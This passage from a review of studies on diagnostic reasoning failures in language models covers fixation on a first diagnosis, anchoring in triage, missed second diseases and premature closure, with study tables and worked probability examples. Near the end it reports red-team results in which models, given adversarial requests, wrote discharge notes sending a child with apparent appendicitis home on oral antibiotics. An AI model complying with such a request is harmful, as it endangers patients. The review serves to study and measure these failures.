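| Version | Baseline | Robust | Trap rate | Twin right, if control solved | Third disease, if control solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.25 | 11.86 | 43.46 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
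| With structured reasoning | 55.49 | 19.94 | 38.32 | 35.9 | 25.7 |
| With learned cases as well | 69.49 | 24.21 | 33.75 | 34.8 | 31.4 |

Robust accuracy doubled, mostly because the agent solved more controls. If it had still solved 29.5% of the twins of the controls it got right, the rise in baseline accuracy alone would have lifted robust accuracy to about 20.5%, accounting for 8.6 of the 12.4 points gained.

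Structured reasoning does seem to have helped with the altered finding itself, raising success on the twins from about 29% to 36%. Learning from earlier cases lowered the trap rate by another 4.6 points, but the share of correct twins fell slightly, to 35%, and the share of answers naming a third disease rose by 5.7 points. So the agent gave up the old diagnosis more often but didn't find the new one more often. These shares come from different sets of solved controls, and the additional controls may have had harder twins, so small differences between the rows don't mean much.

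The learning stage also gave ECR-Agent an advantage over the models in the first table. The agent practiced on 853 cases from a separate set of 10,689 pairs, which the researchers built from DDXPlus's training data by the same four steps. When it got one wrong, GPT-5 gave feedback for up to three rounds, and the agent saved its reasoning once it reached the right answer. It therefore learned how these 49 diseases look in this dataset, while the other models saw no solved cases. A fairer comparison would give the plain model the same 853 cases as examples, and a stronger test would use cases from another source to evaluate the agent.

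Two multi-agent systems also ran on Qwen3-32B. MDAgents, in which copies of the model debate in different roles, had a baseline accuracy of 29.70%, a robust accuracy of 10.34% and a trap rate of 40.34%. The corresponding figures for DyLAN, which selects the agents that seem to contribute most, were 32.11%, 8.11% and 41.69%. Both systems had slightly lower trap rates than the single model, but they were less accurate on the controls. The paper nevertheless concludes that such systems amplify bias because agents converge on the same wrong answer. Other studies have found that agents conform. MDAgents got the altered twin right for 34.8% of the controls it solved, the same share as ECR-Agent, although it solved fewer than half as many controls.

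Altering findings can also be part of making a diagnosis. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes specialist agents that edit selected findings in a case to see how the competing diagnoses change. This should reveal a diagnosis that doesn't depend on the evidence given for it, provided that the model responds sensibly to the edits, but the results for GPT-5 suggest that the model often wouldn't respond sensibly.

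### How far the pairs can be trusted

The most important choice in building *MedEinst* was to use cases where two diseases are almost equally likely. The controls are supposed to be typical cases, but in most of them the reference differential gives the rival disease nearly the same probability as the correct one. Someone who agreed with those probabilities would do little better than guess between the two. This helps explain why even GPT-5 solved only 54% of the controls. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), general models got between 81% and 95% of DDXPlus diagnoses right, although they also recommended examinations in that test.

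Near-ties can't explain every low score. Med42-8B, a small medical model, solved only 6.51% of the *MedEinst* controls, but Liao and colleagues found that it got 73.4% of ordinary DDXPlus cases right when it could choose from a list of candidates. On the controls, it may have struggled both with the diagnosis and with answering without a list.

For an ideal reasoner, the altered twin should be the easier case. Suppose that the original finding is four times as common in the old disease as in the new one, and that its replacement is four times as common in the new disease. If the control is tied at 1 to 1, removing the first finding and adding the second gives

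odds of the old disease against the new one = 1 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16

so the new disease has a probability of about 94%. A model that solves the control and then misses the twin looks bad by this calculation.

But the model may not have started from a tie. If it judged the old disease 20 times as likely in the control, the same edit would leave the odds at 20/16, and it would still choose the old disease after giving the new finding its full weight. Whether that choice was wrong depends on whether the model's starting odds were more accurate than the reference odds. Fansi Tchango and colleagues got the reference probabilities by rescaling the rule-based program's scores to add up to 1, so they are not measured frequencies. The four steps also don't include running that program on the altered cases, so nothing confirms that the edit would have changed the program's first choice.

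The judges don't settle this either, because their instructions name the new diagnosis and ask whether the evidence makes it "plausible and likely", but not whether it is more likely than the old one. A case that fits both diseases could therefore pass. All three judges were also among the models tested. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 29% and 20% of the twins right after solving the control, even though the benchmark keeps only cases in which at least two of the three judges accepted the answer. Perhaps they recognized the new diagnosis when it was named but failed to think of it unprompted, or perhaps many altered cases still support both diseases. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, because they count only one answer per case. Top-3 accuracy would show whether the models ranked the new disease second or third.

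It is also unclear how many of the errors are examples of the Einstellung effect. The effect requires the original diagnosis to be the more familiar one, but the filter selected pairs of diseases that were nearly tied, not pairs in which one was better known. The researchers did find high trap rates for pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, which can resemble common conditions such as anxiety and flu. Editing cases in both directions, from the common disease to the rare one and from the rare one to the common one, would test this properly. A model that relies on familiarity should keep the original diagnosis much more often when the edit goes from common to rare.

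The chest pain example has a simpler explanation. The altered twin still says that the man's relatives have had a collapsed lung, so a model that keeps this diagnosis may be responding to its name in the text, whatever the model has learned about young men with sudden chest pain. Liao and colleagues found that small models can respond strongly to such a cue. They removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, from cases in which that was the correct diagnosis. One model's preference for the disease fell sharply, though the disease still ranked first, and another model switched to a different disease.

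### Whether stronger models do worse

*MedEinst* sums up its results as "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness", arguing that larger models learn common patterns so well that they filter out contrary evidence. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest baseline accuracy of the single models, and both had trap rates above 50%.

The other results offer little support for this. Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, had the highest trap rate, 66.10%. Among the Qwen3 models, the trap rate fell from 54% at 14 billion parameters to 43% at 32 billion and stayed there at 235 billion. Across all 15 single models, the correlation between baseline accuracy and trap rate in the published scores is about 0.49, but it drops to about 0.26 without the two smallest models, which had lower trap rates because they often switched to a third disease. GPT-5 also had the highest robust accuracy of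 any single model, so Gemini 2.5 Pro is the better example of a capable model that keeps its original answer unusually often.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the Einstellung effect, used a different design, with 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar response is wrong. Some questions contain a detail that makes the usual diagnosis impossible. In one, a patient on blood thinners is less alert than normal, which would usually suggest a brain bleed and call for an urgent scan, but the patient was born without a brain. The correct answer is to get more clinical information. Other questions put a test result near a cutoff that would usually trigger treatment, but include a reason the cutoff doesn't apply. About half of the questions offer the option of seeking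 more information.

Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. One question called for rejecting a repeat blood pressure reading, but o1 claimed that special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead. The models were also overconfident, repeatedly giving the same wrong answer over 15 runs.

Kim and colleagues tried to rule out missing knowledge as the cause of wrong answers by including only questions that a majority of three physicians thought reasonable for a new medical graduate. But the questions have no matched controls, so a wrong answer could also come from poor logic or from misreading an odd scenario. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the questions measure the Einstellung effect specifically, and that physicians are unlikely to see such cases.

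Newer models do much better on the same questions. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, tested reasoning models at their highest effort setting. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%. Its score and those of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' score. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians had missed, Claude was consistently right on 55% and consistently wrong on 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched physicians on this test despite doing badly on *MedEinst*. Some of the improvement could come from newer models having seen the questions, which are public, but Shidara and colleagues also found that reasoning models beat models without reasoning.

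Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (*Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, 2026) included the questions in a test of 77 models. Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters scored 7.3%, 29.7%, 27.3% and 41.7%, compared with 23.0% for random guessing. Across all their tests, which they chose for difficulty, larger models and models trained to reason generally did better, though even the best had trouble passing 50%. These results don't suggest that stronger models are more prone to the effect.

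The closest replication of *MedEinst* on newer models is by Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026), in *MamaBench*. Three clinicians wrote 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, birth and childhood illness, changing as few details as possible to shift the diagnosis. These are the results for models working without reference documents:

| Model | Baseline | Robust | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 60.8% | 25.8% |
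| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 45.6% | 40.0% |
| Nemotron 120B | 72.4% | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 27.2% | 50.4% |

Here the two models with the best baseline accuracy have the lowest trap rates, and the weakest model has the highest. The rates are not comparable with those in *MedEinst*, because Adewuyi and colleagues count any wrong answer on the altered twin, not just the old diagnosis. By their definition, GPT-5's trap rate on *MedEinst* would be 71%. GPT-5.4's rate here is far lower, at 25.6%, but the cases are very different. Clinicians wrote these cases individually, and nobody selected them for having two nearly tied diagnoses.

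Adewuyi and colleagues also tested a remedy for models that search reference documents. The two cases in a pair are so similar that an ordinary search returns nearly the same documents for both. Their method extracts each of the patient's details, checks whether the documents cover it, and searches again if they don't. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reduced the trap rate from 25.8% to 20.3% and raised the number of pairs with both answers right by about nine. In tests with GPT-4o, checking coverage without a second search made no difference. Adding instructions on how to reason improved the results, and the second search improved them further.

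The full counts for GPT-4o with this method raise doubt about whether the trap rate measures fixation. The model solved 167 of the original cases and missed the altered twin in 60 of those pairs (35.9%). It also missed the twin in 18 of the 50 pairs whose original case it had got wrong (36.0%). If the main problem were holding on to a correct first diagnosis, the first rate should be higher than the second. Many of the failures may instead come from difficult cases, or from answers that the automated grader rejected for leaving out a detail such as severity. But the counts don't rule out fixation. When one case in a pair is hard for the model, the other often is too, which would raise the second rate and hide the difference.

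## Anchoring on the first findings, and missing a second disease

Those paired cases give the model everything about the patient at once. In practice, a patient names one complaint and the other findings come out over minutes or days. A model may then also give the first findings too much weight, or correctly find one disease but overlook another that the patient has.

### Rating urgency as a conversation grows

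Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, studied anchoring in emergency triage, where a nurse decides how soon a patient needs care. Urgency runs from level 1, for a patient who needs immediate lifesaving treatment, to level 5, for one who needs no tests or procedures. Because the task is to judge urgency, the results bear on how models use evidence that arrives in stages, but not on whether they name the right disease.

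Language models wrote 425 simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient from hospital records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. Six models rated each conversation at five checkpoints: after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), and after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining turns. The models also rated the 425 original records, which present the complaint, symptoms and vital signs together.

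The score is quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the correct levels and penalizes large errors more than small ones:

κ = 1 − [ Σᵢⱼ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ ] / [ Σᵢⱼ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ ]

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of patients whose correct level is i and whom the model put at level j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the model assigned levels at random, using each level as often as it actually did. An error of one level has a weight of 1, and an error of four levels has a weight of 16. Perfect agreement scores 1, and a model that gave every patient the same level would score 0.

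| Model | Full record | First four turns | Whole conversation | Model decides when to answer (50 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.280 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.295 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.009 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.195 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.016 |

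No model clearly improved between the first four turns and the end of the conversation, and the two Qwen models got reliably worse. Final scores were higher on the clinician-written conversations, ranging from 0.481 to 0.629, but again no model clearly gained from the later turns. With only 50 conversations, that test could have missed a moderate improvement.

For the last column, each model could give a level at a checkpoint or wait for the next one. Three clinicians did the same task on the same 50 simulated conversations and scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. They tended to wait longer, while most models answered after a quarter or half of the remaining turns. Waiting longer would probably not have been enough for the models to match the clinicians, because the models' ratings of whole conversations were no better than their early ones.

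The clinicians scored high even though one of them had worked in an emergency department for only three months, so the conversations contained enough information to rate the patients well. The models mostly chose levels 2 and 3, although the test had about as many patients at each of the other levels. They also agreed with each other (average kappa about 0.7) much more than with the correct answers, so a majority vote would repeat their shared errors.

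Srirag and colleagues tried three alternatives to the plain prompt: turning on the models' inference-time reasoning, instructing them to make a plan and then follow it, and taking the majority of five answers. Given the whole conversation, all six models scored highest with the plain prompt in both sets. But none of the alternatives included an instruction to question the first impression, so we can't conclude much from this result about prompts designed to counter anchoring. The planning prompt also ended with an instruction to choose the most urgent level that fit, which may have made the models' ratings too high.

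### Removing, delaying and shuffling the opening

The researchers edited the simulated conversations and measured the change in kappa to find out which turns mattered. They deleted the first four turns, moved them to the end, shuffled the pairs of turns, or deleted parts of the first half that came after those four turns. The ranges below cover all six models.

| Edit | Change after four turns | Change after the whole conversation |
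|---|---|---|
| Opening deleted | −0.206 to −0.026 | −0.089 to −0.010 |
| Opening moved to the end | same as deleted | −0.034 to +0.013 |
| Turns shuffled | −0.253 to −0.092 | −0.025 to +0.018 |
| Later turns deleted | close to 0 | −0.023 to +0.012 |

The paper concludes that the models anchor on the chief complaint at every checkpoint. The middle column shows that the opening is the most useful part of a short conversation, as expected, since the chief complaint and first vital signs settle many of the most urgent cases. The last column does not fit anchoring in the strict sense. If a model gave the opening too much weight because it came first, moving it to the end should change the ratings, but neither moving it nor shuffling the turns reliably changed the final score. Individual ratings may still have changed in ways that cancelled out.

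Deleting the opening also did little harm by the end, perhaps because patients repeat themselves. When asked to write a chief complaint from the later turns alone, the models came reasonably close to the recorded one. Claude and GPT-5.5 also picked out warning signs in those turns, and they agreed on more of them for the most urgent patients (3.8 per simulated case) than for the least urgent (1.8). So the models could find relevant information in the later turns, but their ratings did not improve with it.

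For the four models with open weights, the researchers also measured surprisal, which is higher when a model gives the correct level a lower probability:

surprisal = −ln p(correct level | conversation so far)

Guessing evenly among the five levels would give a surprisal of ln 5, or 1.61. On the simulated conversations, average surprisal rose for all four models. For Qwen 3.5 27B it rose from 2.51 to 3.71, equivalent to the correct level's probability falling from 8% to 2.4%. Later turns therefore changed the models' estimates, and on average lowered the probability they gave to the correct level.

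A few confident mistakes can dominate the average surprisal, which is why Gemma 4 31B had the highest surprisal, ending at 10.27, despite having the best agreement with the correct levels. Surprisal would also rise if a model stayed wrong about the same patients while becoming more certain. On the clinician-written conversations, it rose for three models and fell for the fourth. Overall, the study is good evidence that models fail to benefit from later information, but weaker evidence that the first turns hold them back.

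### Revising a diagnosis over three rounds

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tracked diagnoses rather than urgency ratings in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. They tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-disease cases, nearly all cancers, which a hematologist wrote for the study. Each case has three rounds: a first outpatient visit, a hospital workup, and a last round with genetic and other specialized results. In each round, the model requests information one item at a time, then gives a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 68.1%.

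In 323 of 630 runs, the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly correct, and in 212 of those (65.6%) the diagnosis was still not fully correct in the last round. The paper calls this pronounced anchoring. Correction rates varied widely by model, from all six early errors for Claude Opus 4.5 to none of nine for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But about half of the 307 runs with a correct first diagnosis (156) were also no longer fully correct by the end, although anchoring would be expected to preserve a correct diagnosis.

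The main reason is that the required answer became more specific. In one case, a 71-year-old man first appears to have myelodysplastic syndrome, in which the bone marrow makes too few healthy blood cells. By the last round, the correct answer is acute myeloid leukemia that has returned or resisted treatment, with features of the earlier disorder, several chromosome abnormalities and a high-risk classification. Of the 29 models that got the first diagnosis right, 26 did not get full credit for the last one.

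Claude Haiku 4.5, one of them, changed its diagnosis from myelodysplastic syndrome to leukemia and mentioned both the chromosome abnormalities and the features of the earlier disorder. This change was in the right direction, and an anchored model would not have made it. The model got only partial credit because it used a different name for the subtype and left out the risk category. Missing information may also have contributed to the incomplete answer, since models obtained only about a quarter of the available results in the last round.

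Braitsch and colleagues looked for anchoring more directly in the written reasoning of 17 models. Their error categories include anchoring, premature closure and satisfaction of search, along with invented findings, contradictions and overlong lists of candidates. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled the reasoning, and the researchers checked a random sample of 50 entries. Claude found errors of any kind in 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%), so anchoring and premature closure must each have been rarer than that. The overall error rate ranged from 1.7% for three models to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B.

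Anchoring, premature closure and satisfaction of search were the most common types of error, but the paper is inconsistent about their order. It names satisfaction of search first, yet also calls anchoring the most frequent cognitive bias, though it defines all three as cognitive biases. In the final round, 58% of diagnoses were not fully correct, far more than the share of evaluations with a labeled error, so most failures came without visible anchoring or premature closure. The models may have made these errors without showing them in their reasoning, or they may simply have lacked a test result or the exact name of a subtype.

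### Emergency cases chosen for a misleading start

Another approach is to select real cases in which the first findings are misleading. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used records of 54 emergency cases from a Chinese hospital, 24 of which had misleading initial findings. Six models answered each case three times, and two emergency physicians scored the answers without knowing which model wrote them. A score of 3 or less out of 5 for diagnosis, next steps or treatment counted as a failure on that part.

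On the misleading cases, the models' failure rates ranged from 6.9% to 26.4%, or about 5 to 19 of each model's 72 answers. Anchoring was likely on these cases, but they have no matched versions with a neutral opening, so some of the failures may come from other difficulties.

Reasoning models did not reliably avoid serious errors. Across all 54 cases, Grok 4, which reasons before answering, gave dangerous advice in 6.8% of its answers, the same rate as DeepSeek V3.1. The rate for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model related to V3.1, was 1.2%. Each model answered each case three times, and in 31 of the 34 case-model pairs with a dangerous answer, at least one of the three answers was safe. If a misleading opening caused these errors, its effect varied from run to run, so asking again in a fresh session might expose some of them.

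### Patients with more than one disease

A model can also get the first diagnosis right and miss another disease. *CLIMB* tests this with synthetic patients who have one to four diseases. The researchers built one set of patients by combining DDXPlus records and another, made up of children, from a clinical decision guide called ePOCT+. Every disease contributes at least one finding that the patient's other diseases do not. Each patient also has one or two unrelated complaints, as real patients often do.

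One model plays the doctor and another plays the patient. The doctor receives the patient's opening complaint and a list of possible diseases, and can ask up to 20 questions. The prompt warns that several diseases may be present and tells the doctor not to stop after finding one. In a second version of the test, the doctor receives the full record at the start.

None of the six models named exactly the right set of diseases in more than 10% of interviews, averaged over patients with one to four diseases. The table shows how often two of them named the exact set for the DDXPlus patients, compared with a simple statistical classifier that read the full record.

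| Diseases present | Classifier | Gemini 3.8 Flash, full record | GPT-5.6, full record | Gemini 3.8 Flash, interview | GPT-5.6, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 76% | 30% | 22% | 27% |
| 2 | 91% | 23% | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 3 | 79.5% | 4% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 | 79% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The classifier was trained on almost 80,000 patients made by the same generator, an advantage no doctor or general model would have. But its scores show that the records usually contain enough information to identify the whole set.

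The all-or-nothing scoring makes the models look worse than they are. One wrong addition makes the whole answer wrong, and models named about two diseases on average even when patients had only one. In interviews, the six models overall found 70% of the diseases in patients with one disease and 32% in patients with four. About 35% of the diseases they named were correct, however many the patient had. The models missed diseases and added wrong ones, and missed diseases became the larger problem as the number present grew.

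All the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so these scores may understate what they can do. Telling the models how many diseases to look for did not solve the problem either.

### Which disease gets found

To separate the effect of the opening findings from the effect of the diseases themselves, the researchers created 195 patients, each with two equally serious diseases. GPT-5.6 interviewed each patient twice, starting once with three findings from one disease and once with three from the other. It named the disease it started with in 65% of interviews and the other disease in 32%. It named both in only 17% of interviews, and named the starting disease without the other in 47%. The gap was smaller for Gemma 4, which named the starting disease in 58% of interviews and the other in 41%.

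The patients were the same both times, so the opening must have caused the difference, but anchoring may not explain all of it. The opening gives the doctor three findings from one disease, while the doctor has to ask about findings from the other. A strict test of anchoring would also reveal every finding by the end and vary only the order.

A second experiment used 97 patients whose two diseases shared some symptoms. After the first complaint, the opening listed either two symptoms of the first disease alone or two that both diseases can cause. GPT-5.6 found the second disease in 51% of interviews that opened with shared symptoms, compared with 37% of the others. But it named both diseases in only 32%, compared with 27% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. With shared symptoms, the model often named the second disease instead of the first.

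Asking more questions did not fix this. GPT-5.6 usually stopped after about seven questions, so the researchers made it continue to 20 and asked for its current diagnoses after each answer. After 20 questions, it had correctly identified an average of 1.3 diseases for patients with two, 1.4 for patients with three and 1.9 for patients with four. The extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. *CLIMB* attributes part of this to questions that stay close to the first hypothesis, but scores were also low with full records, so better questions alone would not be enough.

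### Why "A or B?" can cause an error

One possible explanation is that the model treats the diseases as competing answers to a single question. *CLIMB* works out what would follow for an idealized doctor whose degrees of belief in the candidate diseases always add up to 1. Suppose that the doctor gives disease A a probability of at least 1 − ε, and that new evidence then raises another disease to s′. A can now have at most 1 − s′, so

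loss of belief in A ≥ s′ − ε

If A starts at 95% and B rises to 40%, A must fall by at least 35 percentage points, even if the new finding has nothing to do with A.

The same assumption also removes the reason to keep looking. With n candidates, the most that any further question can be expected to tell this doctor is

expected information ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(n − 1)

where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. With 49 candidates and 95% belief in A, the limit is 0.57 bits, and at 99% it is 0.14. A doctor who considered B separately, and thought it as likely as not, could still gain a full bit by settling whether B was present. Satisfaction of search would then follow from the way the doctor framed the question, without any fatigue or carelessness.

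An invented example shows how this affects a comparison. Suppose a patient belongs to a group in which 30% have disease A, 20% have disease B, and having one does not affect the chance of having the other. One finding occurs in 80% of patients with A and 10% of those without it. A second finding occurs at the same rates in patients with and without B. The patient has both findings.

| Possibility | At the start | After A's finding | After both findings |
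|---|---|---|---|
| Neither disease | 56% | 18% | 8% |
| A only | 24% | 62% | 26% |
| B only | 14% | 5% | 15% |
| Both diseases | 6% | 15% | 52% |
| A, if the choice is only "A or B?" | 63% | 93% | 63% |

The patient most likely has both diseases, but someone who may choose only A or B will pick A and miss B. The forced choice also distorts the probability of A. B's finding is equally common with and without A, so it should leave that probability at 77%. In the forced choice, the probability drops from 93% to 63% because evidence for B automatically counts against A.

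The usual way of comparing two diseases by their likelihood ratios has the same limitation, because it assumes the patient has exactly one of them. Some tests build in this assumption. For example, CARE's chest X-ray test left out patients with both conditions.

Confirming one disease can be a good reason to consider another less likely. Suppose instead that A and B each cause the same symptom in 80% of patients, and that 10% of people with neither disease also have it. Seeing the symptom raises the probability of B from 20% to 41%. If a test then confirms A, the probability of B falls to 23%, close to where it started, because A already explains the symptom. Confirming A weakens the evidence for B from symptoms they share, but not from symptoms that only B explains.

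It is less clear that real models reason in this either-or way. *CLIMB* presents its doctor as a reference for comparison, not as a description of how language models work inside. Its best test checked whether, in patients with respiratory diseases, adding a second disease made the first harder to recognize. With the full record, GPT-5.6's success on the first disease fell from 85.7% to 77.4%, while that of a classifier that judged each disease separately fell from 96.4% to 92.9%. GPT-5.6's extra loss could be due to chance. When both were given a shorter set of findings chosen by a decision tree, the extra loss was larger, at 8.9 points, and statistically reliable. The experiment with shared symptoms does not settle the question, because a model could produce the same result either by treating diseases as mutually exclusive or by judging each one separately.

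### Allowing "both" and "neither"

A comparison prompt can avoid forcing the choice by judging each disease on its own first:

1. For disease A, list the findings that support it and those that count against it. Do not count evidence for B as evidence against A.
2. Do the same for disease B.
3. State whether one patient can have both diseases at the same time.
4. Answer "A only", "B only", "both", "neither" or "unresolved". Answer "both" only if each disease explains at least one finding that the other does not.
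5. List any important findings that the answer leaves unexplained.

The third step matters because some pairs of diagnoses are mutually exclusive, such as two contradictory states of the same disease. Other pairs overlap by definition. Influenza is an infection of the airways, so a model that names both influenza and a respiratory infection hasn't found a second disease. "Unresolved" can't replace "both", because "both" is a definite diagnosis and "unresolved" means the evidence is inconclusive. The fourth step uses the rule that *CLIMB* used to build its patients, which is sometimes too strict for real cases. A patient can have two diseases with no finding that clearly belongs to the second, and the right response is then another test.

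For longer lists of diseases, asking the model whether each one is present is better than asking it to choose among combinations. Two diseases allow four combinations, but five allow 32 and ten allow 1,024.

*CLIMB* does not test these instructions, but the results with its own prompts give reason for caution. Those prompts already said that the patient might have several diseases, yet in interviews GPT-5.6 named both diseases in only 17% of the patients built to test the opening. Allowing several answers can also lead to false diagnoses. Among respiratory patients with a single disease, GPT-5.6 named two or more in 45% of cases even when it had the full record. A useful test of a "both" option would therefore need patients with one disease as well as patients with two, and would count both false and missed second diagnoses. It would also need patients with none of the listed diseases. Every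 patient in *CLIMB* had at least one, so its scores cannot show whether a model would answer "neither" when it should.

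## Committing too early, and asking the question that separates candidates

An option such as "neither" or "unresolved" helps only if models use it, and often they don't. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models on 500 questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They removed the correct option from half the questions in each set, mixed these with the unchanged questions, and told the models to choose the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate.

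They then repeated the test with a safety prompt that required a model to abstain unless it was highly confident in one option. The prompt included the statement that "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess". The table shows how often each model chose an answer when none was correct.

| Model | MedQA, plain prompt | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA, plain prompt | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
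|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

With the safety prompt, four of the models scored an average of one percentage point lower on the questions that still had a correct option. Grok 3, which improved most on the unanswerable questions, had a larger drop.

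Whether the prompt helps overall depends on how often the correct option is missing. For the other four models, it prevented a wrong choice on about 18% of the unanswerable questions and lost a correct answer on about 1% of the rest. If both mistakes are equally bad, the prompt does more good than harm when more than about 5% of questions have no correct option, and in this test 50% had none.

Choosing from a list with no correct option isn't quite the same as settling on a diagnosis too early, because these vignettes still contained every finding needed for the answer. A model might have identified the right disease, failed to find it among the options, and picked the nearest one because exam questions nearly always have a correct answer. Or it might never have identified the right disease. Asking for a diagnosis before showing the options would show which happened. MedQA also includes questions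 about treatment, and the second-best treatment may be reasonable once the best one is removed.

A closer test of premature closure would keep the options and remove the decisive finding, so that the right response is to ask for it. Still, the result matters for contrastive prompting, which starts from a list that may not include the correct disease. If it doesn't, a model that is reluctant to reject every option will compare the wrong candidates and choose one.

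### Patients who leave things out

Handler and colleagues also tested the models on 861 conversations from HealthBench, a public collection with scoring criteria from physicians. Here premature closure meant giving confident or specific guidance when the model should have asked for more information, expressed uncertainty or sent the patient for care. They also used 191 adversarial requests, which physicians had written to draw out unsafe answers.

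| Model | HealthBench, plain prompt | HealthBench, safety prompt | Adversarial, plain prompt | Adversarial, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 16% | 74% | 54% |
| Grok 3 | 24% | 16% | 90% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25% | 19% | 59% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 28% | 77% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45% | 38% | 91% | 82% |

The HealthBench averages combine very different results for different types of question. The models closed prematurely in 73 to 96% of cases on 181 questions that lacked important context but showed no sign of danger, and in only 5 to 36% on 180 that lacked context but might be urgent. They seem to react much better to warning signs than to missing information. The overall rates also include 250 questions with enough context for a direct answer, where answering directly could hardly count as a failure. Without those, the average rate rises from 30% to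 about 42%.

The 73 to 96% figure should be read carefully, however, because the judges counted any direct answer that didn't ask for clarification. In one example, a patient described recurrent hand tremors and little else. Grok 3 replied with a detailed differential diagnosis and interim advice, then recommended follow-up care. Handler and colleagues present this as premature closure, but listing possible causes is nearly the opposite of settling on one. The model erred by giving advice without asking the patient any questions.

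The safety prompt for conversations told the models to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent and to express uncertainty if they lacked information, but it did not tell them to ask questions either. It helped most where its instructions applied. On the possibly urgent questions, Grok 3's rate fell from 19.6% to 6.1% and Claude's from 12.3% to 4.5%. Over all 861 questions, the models improved by only 4 to 8 points. When the models had enough context, they asked for clarification or urged care in 3.5% of conversations with either prompt, so the safety prompt did not make them noticeably more hesitant in those cases. The plain prompt may itself have made the models do worse, since it asked for a "clear, direct" response.

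Some of the adversarial failures have little to do with diagnosis and come from following unsafe instructions. One request described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and told the model to write discharge notes with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude wrote the notes under both prompts, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis.

Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also judged the conversations, and the main results use GPT-5.4's judgments. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of premature closure on HealthBench, so it may have favored answers like its own, though it did not rank itself first on the adversarial requests. The judges' agreement on premature closure had a kappa of 0.685. If each judge flagged about 30% of the answers, they disagreed on roughly 13%, which is more than the safety prompt's whole effect on HealthBench. A judge's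 consistent errors would partly cancel out when comparing two prompts, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The exam results don't depend on a judge, because a program can count whether a model chose an option.

### How much a question is worth

A model that recognizes that it lacks information still has to decide what to ask. One way is to choose the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits. For candidates with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

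H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which is 0 when one disease is certain and 1 when two are equally likely. The expected information gain of a yes-or-no question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

gain = H(now) − [ P(yes) × H(after yes) + P(no) × H(after no) ]

Suppose disease A has a probability of 60% and disease B 40%, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. A feature occurs in 90% of patients with A and 20% of those with B, so the patient will have it with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. If the patient has it, the probability of A rises to 0.54/0.62, or 87%, and the entropy falls to 0.55 bits. If not, the probability of A falls to 16% and the entropy to 0.63 bits. The average of these two entropies, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.58 bits, so asking about the feature reduces the entropy by about 0.39 bits on average.

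The table compares that question with two others. The last column shows how often a physician would be right after hearing the answer and choosing the more likely disease. Without asking any question, the physician would be right 60% of the time.

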